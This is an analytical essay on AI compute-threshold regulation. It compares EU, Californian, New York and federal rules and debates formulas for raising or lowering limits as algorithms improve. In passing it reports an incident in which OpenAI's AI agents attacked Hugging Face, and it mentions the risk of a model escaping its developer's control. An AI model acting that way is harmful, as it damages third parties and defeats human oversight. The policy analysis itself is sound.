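Heim and Koessler think that even a dynamic threshold should let regulators make changes, because people will learn more about which models are risky. This is sensible, but if an official can easily override the schedule, companies can't plan around it and the lobbying returns. A compromise would be to let the regulator postpone a scheduled rise on its own authority but require a new law to bring one forward.

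The rules in force all set fixed thresholds for training compute, but they differ in who may amend them. No government has adopted a threshold that changes on a schedule or is tied to another measure.

### The European Union

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act empowers and requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk "when necessary". The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Under Article 97, such an act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either of them can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can therefore change the threshold much faster than the EU can pass a new law.

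The Act is less clear about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Under Article 51(3), thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", and the developments to consider include algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch models with a given level of ability. But the Act also defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Heim and Koessler take this to mean the models at or above the frontier at any given time. On that reading, the threshold has to follow the frontier, so it must rise when the largest training runs are growing fourfold a year.

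Heim and Koessler also suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency in Article 51(3) rests on a misunderstanding. A cheaper or faster chip lets more people afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't change what that model can do. That may be a reason to raise the threshold and spare smaller developers, but the regulator would then accept more risk in return for less paperwork. They add that the article leaves out two important reasons for an update, namely a better understanding of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them. The Commission thus has a lot of discretion, and lobbyists on either side can cite the Act in support.

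An outdated threshold does less harm in Europe than it might elsewhere, because exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose that risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Both routes take effort, but neither requires amending the threshold.

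The Commission has also set a lower threshold that it can change alone. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to meet some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data, but it doesn't say how much compute makes a model general-purpose. The Commission added a figure in its July 2025 guidelines. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions, such as a model that used that much compute but can only transcribe speech.

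In the consultation that spring, the Commission had proposed 10^22 FLOP, so it raised the threshold tenfold before anyone had to comply with it. The final guidelines explain 10^23 as roughly what developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. This follows a recital in the AI Act that treats models of at least that size as general. The arithmetic supports the change fairly well. By the 6 × N × D formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after 17 trillion, and by 2025 developers were training even small models on more than 17 trillion. The higher threshold excludes language models such as Sarvam-1 and Llama-3.2-1B, at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, which the proposed one would have covered.

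This is the closest example of a government raising a very low threshold, but it happened while the rule was still being drafted. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have changed a training-compute threshold already in force. The Commission's threshold for systemic risk is still 10^25.

### The American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of 2023 also paired a fixed threshold with a power to amend it. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The general threshold was still 10^26 operations when the order lapsed. American bills often combine a high compute threshold inspired by the order with a test of cost or revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center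 for Strategic and International Studies.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the leading example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers of these models have to report serious safety incidents, but heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The review clause is weak because only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

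New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26. Illinois has since become the third state with a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would give officials more power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the government adjust the thresholds by rule as the technology changes (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). An under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules.

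The FRONTIER Act's duties grow with the size of the developer. An earlier draft relied on revenue, so a company with plenty of capital but no sales could have trained frontier models without any duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill closed that gap by setting no revenue floor for its lowest tier. A developer that trains past the compute line would have to meet the transparency and reporting duties from that day. Only the top tier, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

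### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's 10^26 FLOP threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. It also praised the bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies. A year later Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The draft set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

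David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected the next day in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He conceded that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed again for federal legislation. The proposed cutoff is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks argued on economic grounds that complying with safety rules carries fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb more easily than a small firm or independent developer. A rule meant to restrain the leading laboratories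 could therefore protect them from competition.

The word "eventually" in the October post is important, because few start-ups today would spend $7 million on the chips for one run of 10^25 FLOP. But a start-up that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP today and increases its compute fourfold a year, the historical rate for notable models, would cross 10^25 in about twenty months. Falling chip prices would allow other start-ups to reach it too. Sacks is therefore right that a threshold fixed at 10^25 would cover more and more companies, but so would any fixed threshold, including 10^26 a few years later. That is a reason to give somebody the power to raise the threshold.

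The comparison with 10^27 is weaker. It matters for a threshold meant to identify the leading companies, but not for one meant to identify models that could do serious harm, because a model doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a larger one. The 10^27 figure may also mislead, since Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule at 10^26 would miss those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

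Anthropic had already answered the more general charge that it wanted rules to hold back its competitors. In August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He thought it too simple to treat all regulation as capture, or all of it as a check on corporate power, and said that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". The reply is fair, but it leaves open how much work the draft would have required from a company that had just crossed 10^25.

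Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court.

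Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes the draft for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, told Hashim that a law that displaces the states should at least create a federal system able to evolve. The draft had a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act but weaker powers above it, so the threshold alone is a poor measure of how strict either proposal is.

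Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days, promising to revise the language on state laws and accepting that it was probably time to "re-evaluate thresholds". Those were the thresholds for deaths and damage that Anthropic had taken from California law, not the compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the response inadequate, mainly because the draft made it so hard to block dangerous models.

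### California's AB 1

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53. The bill would lower California's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. If it passes, lawmakers will have lowered a threshold already in force.

The compute threshold is only a small part of AB 1. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that under SB 53 it was unclear whether developers had to report any of the past year's incidents, including one in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. AB 1 would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally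 or releasing them. The state could issue emergency orders and would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers.

Those evaluators and the other strongest requirements would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This second test is the best available answer to Sacks, because a start-up that crossed 10^25 FLOP would owe the basic duties but would not have a state evaluator in its office. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill, argues that its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be "actively disadvantaged". Mowshowitz says the same of SB 27, a companion bill that would limit the share of compute a company spends on AI research.

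Amodei has pointed to the $500 million revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as protection for smaller companies, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. A spending test can also exempt companies that ought to face the heavier duties. At the prices in Heim and Koessler's estimate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times AB 1's compute threshold, costs about $70 million in chips. A developer could train one such model a year and keep its spending under $100 million if the rest of its research cost less than $30 million.

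| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute line | Test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | 10^25 FLOP | None based on company size |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | In use | 10^23 FLOP | None based on company size |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |
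| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | 10^26 operations | Several tiers of developer size |
| California, AB 1 | Introduced in December 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Over $100 million a year on frontier research and development |

Congress could still take the decision away from California. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI, as Hashim points out, much as Anthropic's draft would. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a broader federal bill, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act passed in its present form, a national threshold of 10^26 would replace California's lower one, and Commerce Department officials would decide when to change it.

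## Why a fixed number comes to mean more: the case for lowering limits

The main reason to lower a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. OpenAI used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24, a seventh as much. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 gets 125.8 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 gets 136.5. A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP, passed in 2022, would have stopped GPT-4 but allowed DeepSeek-V3, a better model, three years later.

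### Effective compute and the constant-ability rule

Effective compute expresses this change as a number. It is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same ability with the methods of an earlier base year:

E = C × g^t

C is the number of FLOP the developer actually uses, t is the number of years since the base year, and g is the factor by which better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given ability each year. If g is 6, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier.

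A fixed limit on C therefore lets E grow by a factor of g every year. A regulator that wants E to stay at its starting level, L₀, has to solve C × g^t = L₀ for C:

L(t) = L₀ ÷ g^t

Any limit that falls more slowly than this gets looser over time. If g is 3 and the regulator halves the limit every year, the permitted effective compute still rises by 50% a year.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Starting from there, three values of g from the literature give very different schedules.

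| g | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the slowest rate, the ban's threshold takes about four years to fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI would leave training unrestricted. At the fastest rate, it gets there early in the second year, and by the end of that year a single H100 could reach the limit in about three days. Nobody could then legally train a new protein model on the scale of ESM2-150M.

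MIRI's treaty is meant to avoid such a schedule by banning research into better methods. If the ban worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the limit could stay where it was. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), also from MIRI, lists several ways the ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them away from its classified research. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a late research ban can't make up for a limit that starts too high.

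### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues made the best-known early estimate of g in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted equations that separate the effect of bigger models and more data from that of newer methods. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time, five to fourteen months, corresponds to values of g from 5.3 down to 1.8.

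An essay revised in February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares this estimate with two others. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The three halving times are close, at eight, six and seven and a half months, but Amodei's figure is an insider's guess, and the prices are for running a model, which can get cheaper without any change in the compute needed to train one.

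A newer estimate is about twice as high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and a different group of colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale falls roughly sixfold a year.

Barnett gives the range in the literature as 3 to 60. The top figure comes from Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, who looked in 2025 at "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a level of ability falls after a developer first reaches it.

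These numbers differ partly because the researchers measured different abilities. Ho's earlier study used text prediction, so it left out gains from training after pretraining. Benchmark scores include those gains, which have been large. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Around that time, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. Test questions leak into training data and developers tune their models for well-known tests, so a newer model may match an older one's score without matching its general ability.

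The estimates also describe developers in different positions. A company at the frontier has to discover how to reach a new level of ability, while those behind it can copy published methods and train on the stronger model's outputs. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, using 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Much of the training text was synthetic, with GPT-4 as a teacher. MIRI's ban would not have applied to Phi-4, although it scores 130.8 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above GPT-4 (the margins of error overlap). Phi-4 came 21 months after GPT-4 and used a twenty-sixth of the compute, which is a six- to sevenfold reduction per year.

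A regulator choosing a value for g has to decide which developers it is worried about. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using every existing model, so a developer training below the limit could learn from models far above it. For that developer, the catch-up rate seems the right one. But that rate probably holds only until the developer matches the models being copied, after which progress should slow to something like the frontier rate. And there is little point in stopping people from reproducing a model they can already download. So although Scher's figure indicates how fast followers can catch up, it is a poor reason to cut a limit sixtyfold every year.

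If the regulator assumed a sixfold yearly gain and the true gain was threefold, its limit would be four times too strict after two years. If the true gain was sixtyfold, the limit would be a hundred times too loose by then.

### Claude models below 10^26

Outsiders who estimate g for recent models mostly have to guess how much compute the leading companies used. Jared Kaplan provided rare direct evidence when he disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP (summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on X that many took far less, and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

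Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. A company can therefore need an enormous amount of compute overall while each of its finished models stays under a legal threshold.

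This is awkward for the state laws that use the 2023 executive order's figure of 10^26. No model in use had reached that figure by mid-2024, but the order's drafters could reasonably expect the most capable models to pass it as training runs grew. Anthropic seems to have expected the same. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, it said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of the models it releases are still below 10^26. Disclosing this also helps Anthropic's case for a lower threshold, since 机器之心 reports that it had been asking for 10^25 since June.

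Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a total for any model, and "most" leaves room for the strongest models to be over the threshold. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded it, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods from 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, in which case matching Fable 5 would now take about 10^26 FLOP. These are guesses, but they fit everything Anthropic has said. Anthropic does not seem to have left out reinforcement learning, since backslashN reports that McCandlish said the figure includes it.

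The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's best unreleased model, whose compute is unknown, scores 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch index, compared with 179.4 for its strongest public model, Fable 5.2. And if any of the smaller Claude models learned from a larger one, leaving the larger model's training out of the compute count would make them look more efficient than they are.

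Other companies may be in a different position. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published by Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is the highest for any model, and the next six highest estimates are for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest. If the estimates are roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 covers OpenAI's leading model but leaves out much of what Anthropic releases, even though the two companies' models are close in ability. On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Opus 5.5 scores 177.4, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in a public one.

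Developers' methods differ, which is a problem for the constant-ability rule because a single g assumes they are the same. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. A limit meant to stop every developer from reaching a given ability has to be based on the most efficient developer's methods, so it will be tighter than necessary for the others.

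### From better methods to a lower limit

Barnett argues that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. The definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad and includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor.

Barnett's argument allows a limit set well below the dangerous level to stay unchanged until progress has used up the margin. But nobody knows how big the margin is, and a regulator that waits for proof that it is gone may not get that proof until someone has trained a dangerous model. The constant-ability rule avoids this problem by preserving whatever margin existed at the start.

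But a value of g justifies a yearly cut only if several other assumptions hold. Danger must depend on a model's absolute ability. Compute must track ability well enough to make a corrected limit useful, and that ability must come mostly from training that the rule counts. If the limit is low, new methods must also help small training runs about as much as large ones.

The claim about absolute ability is fairly strong, because a larger model elsewhere doesn't make a dangerous one safer, and cheaper training lets more people build one. But defences improve too. Software companies can use newer models to find and fix flaws before attackers with older models exploit them, so a level of hacking ability that was alarming one year may be manageable three years later. Defences improve much more slowly in biology, where they may require developing and manufacturing a vaccine, so holding ability constant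 is a better target there than in cybersecurity.

A government that only wants to watch the most advanced models needs the opposite, a threshold that rises with the largest training runs.

### Hooker's case against compute as a proxy

Adjusting a compute threshold to account for better methods makes sense only if compute is a decent measure of risk. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that it isn't, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Some harms appear far below either threshold. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but researchers found these effects in models much smaller than the thresholds would cover.

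Much of Hooker's evidence is that small models can beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon-180B, and Aya 23 8B beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the number of large models that scored below the best small one grew over two years. Hooker attributes this to cleaner data, better training after pretraining, and techniques that use extra computation when the model runs.

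These comparisons do less damage to the case for compute thresholds than they seem to, because they are based on parameter counts, which exaggerate the drop in compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, against 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon-180B. The smaller model has less than a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in the seven months between the two releases is still very fast, and a falling limit is meant to offset this kind of change. A supporter of lower limits can therefore accept nearly all of Hooker's evidence and conclude that the threshold should be lowered.

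Hooker's more serious objection is that the movement is too irregular to correct. Despite a large literature, researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The formula L₀ ÷ g^t keeps effective compute constant, but effective compute is an average over many tasks. A new method might greatly improve one ability, such as finding software flaws, and leave most others unchanged. A regulator using the average would then lower the limit too little for the increase in danger. Estimating g more carefully would not fix this. The regulator would need separate estimates for the abilities that matter most, and researchers can measure those only after the models exist.

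Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, and would use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The index would help with the problem of averages, but the percentile would create a new problem for anyone worried about absolute ability, because if the whole field becomes more capable, a model as strong as last year's leaders can fall below this year's threshold. A percentile based on compute would also tend to rise as training runs grow, while the constant-ability rule requires the threshold to fall.

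### Ability that a training count misses

No current law puts a duty on inference, so a developer or user can add ability after training without affecting the compute total that the law counts. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports giving AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, increasingly large token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

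The effect was larger for hacking. AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they do so on tasks that would take about 14 hours. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

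Running a model for 50 million tokens takes very little compute compared with training. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 10^19 FLOP, leaving aside some overheads. That is a tenth of a 10^20 limit. No training threshold could be low enough to prevent gains of this kind in a model that already exists.

One response is to lower the training limit once, to leave room for what inference can add. Heim and Koessler suggest this sort of allowance for improvements made after pretraining. The right size is hard to choose because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. With the same increase in budget, one recent model went from completing tasks of about 40 minutes to completing tasks of about four hours. The gain also depends on the work, and is greatest where an agent can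 check its own results, as in programming. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold.

Reinforcement learning leaves a different gap in compute limits, even when they count it along with pretraining, because a given amount of it can add much more ability than the same amount of pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure OpenAI has proposed as a basis for limits. They scored 127 and 149 for ability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133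 and 140. Pretraining loss does not reflect such gains because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

A rule that counted only pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, could easily have treated GPT-4o and o3 the same. Counting all compute would give o3 a higher total, but that total might still understate how much had changed. Reinforcement learning probably also explains some of the disagreement about g, since estimates based on text prediction miss its effects and estimates based on benchmarks include them.

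With distillation, somebody else used the missing compute to train the teacher model, perhaps years earlier. Anthony Aguirre's method adds the teacher's training to the student's total, while the European Commission's leaves it out. The choice affects which value of g a regulator should use. If the regulator leaves out the teacher's training, a distilled model looks very efficient, and the limit has to fall quickly to keep up with similar models. If the regulator includes it, most of that apparent efficiency gain disappears, and the limit can fall more slowly. A regulator that counted the teacher's training and also used the fast catch-up rate would correct for distillation twice.

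### Whether small runs gain as much

Most people interested in g study the largest models, and their estimates may not apply to a run of 10^20 or 10^22 FLOP. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates why with a hypothetical mixture-of-experts design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Some innovations even make training less efficient at small scale.

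The measured gain then depends on the scale at which a company compares its methods. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The gain looks about threefold. If the company instead tried the new methods at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP, it might find that the old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5. Davidson thinks the difference is small for companies that compare their models every few months. It could be very large for a regulator that measured g on frontier models and applied it to runs a hundred thousand times smaller.

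Experiments suggest that better algorithms have increased what a fixed amount of compute can do, especially in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in small models and looked up published results for others. Earlier work had estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold for the period, but they could account for less than a hundredfold at small scale. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run.

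A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. If that were the right rate for small runs, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would only need to fall to 4.4 × 10^21 in two years to hold constant the ability of a model trained at the limit. A regulator using the sixfold rate would cut it to 2.8 × 10^20, about a sixteenth of that, and would forbid a lot of protein modelling without any gain in safety.

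However, the experiments stop in 2023 and didn't cover distillation, which helps small models in particular. Someone who trains a small model on a frontier model's outputs benefits from every improvement that went into the frontier model, including those that work only at large scale. A limit at 10^22 should probably fall more slowly than one at 10^25 if the rule counts the frontier model's compute, and perhaps just as fast if it doesn't.

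## The case for raising limits on a schedule

The two most detailed proposals for a limit that rises on a schedule appeared in 2023. Both came from writers who wanted to restrict large training runs, not from companies that wanted to use more compute.

### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the permitted growth is 58% a year, or a hundredfold every decade. The largest runs were then growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a rate that would make them 100,000 times larger in ten years. Under the target, the same growth would take 25 years.

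The target imitates the 2°C goal of the Paris climate agreement, a number that governments and companies can share while they disagree about policies and even about reasons. The limit for a given year is:

L(year) = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022))

The schedule starts at 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and rises to 10^25 in 2027, 10^26 in 2032 and 4 × 10^29 in 2050. Nardo estimated from the trend that the starting limit was about the size of the largest runs. Nardo set the start at 1 January 2022, then more than a year in the past, because a schedule that began on the day of the negotiations would reward anyone who delayed them.

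Because of the early date, GPT-4 had already exceeded the limit. Nardo put its training at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so under the target OpenAI would have had to hold it back until March 2029. One commenter thought this would make the idea fail, since everyone without a GPT-4 of their own would be agreeing to second-class status until then. The gap between the largest models and the limit has since grown. At Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-6 Astra would not be allowed until late 2036.

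Those dates are based on raw FLOP, but Nardo suggests measuring the "effective training footprint" instead. A model built on another model inherits its footprint, and a system made of several models gets the sum of theirs. If a major innovation divides the FLOP needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model trained with it is multiplied by the same factor. That last rule turns the target into a limit on effective compute. If methods improve threefold a year and the rule captures all of the improvement, the raw limit for 2026 is 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24, and it falls to 1.7 × 10^21 by 2032 even though the scheduled footprint limit rises.

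Nardo may not have intended that. The phrase "major algorithmic innovation" could exclude the steady accumulation of small improvements, and Nardo left the measure out of the target so that people could agree on the number first. But a growth target of 0.2 OOMs a year in raw FLOP is a very different policy from the same target in effective compute, and anyone who agreed to the number would soon have to choose between them.

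### Thresholds that rise every day

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, drew up rules with two moving thresholds. The AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists these rules as a way to reduce the risk of a "lab leak" accident during training.

Inspectors must watch any training run above the lower "Frontier" threshold. They work for a state or an international body and have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They test the unfinished model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute budget, and can pause the run if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal. A developer may train above the higher "Horizon" threshold only if a supermajority of an expert board finds the safety case convincing and the representatives of every participating country agree.

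Both thresholds rise slightly every calendar day, on an explicit schedule, to avoid the shock that might follow the end of a pause. When a discovery makes training more efficient, they are lowered through a very fast formal procedure that requires a vote by a neutral international board of experts. The rules don't specify the starting thresholds or the daily rate. Nardo's rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would be about 0.13% a day.

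The count is nearly as inclusive as Anthony Aguirre's and goes back to September 2021. A developer who starts from random numbers and from data that provably existed before that date doesn't have to trace anything further. The rules also weight each multiplication by its number format, with 0.7 for a common 4-bit format, 1 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit and 1.33 for 64-bit. Dalrymple offers these weights as examples and would base the final ones on experiments.

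This design is sensible in both directions, since the rises happen without a yearly argument and the board can respond to a sudden discovery before the next review. But the cuts could easily outweigh the rises. If a discovery reduced the compute needed for training to a third and the board cut both thresholds to match, daily rises at Nardo's rate would take almost two and a half years to undo the cut. With one such discovery a year, the thresholds would fall by nearly half each year.

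A more practical weakness is that progress can come through small, steady improvements instead of discoveries. A developer that made training 10% more efficient every month would triple its efficiency in a year while giving the board little to vote on. Companies also keep their best methods secret, which prevents the board from responding to them.

### Ten years from 10^20 to 10^22

If the hypothetical limit of 10^20 FLOP rises by 0.2 OOMs a year, it reaches 10^22 after ten years. This schedule looks cautious, since MIRI's draft treaty would leave training below that final level unrestricted. The table shows what happens if methods improve threefold a year (g = 3).

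| Year | Limit as written (FLOP) | Equivalent with the methods of year 0 | Limit that would let effective compute grow only 58% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^20 | 5.3 × 10^19 |
| 3 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| 5 | 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 10^22 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^17 |

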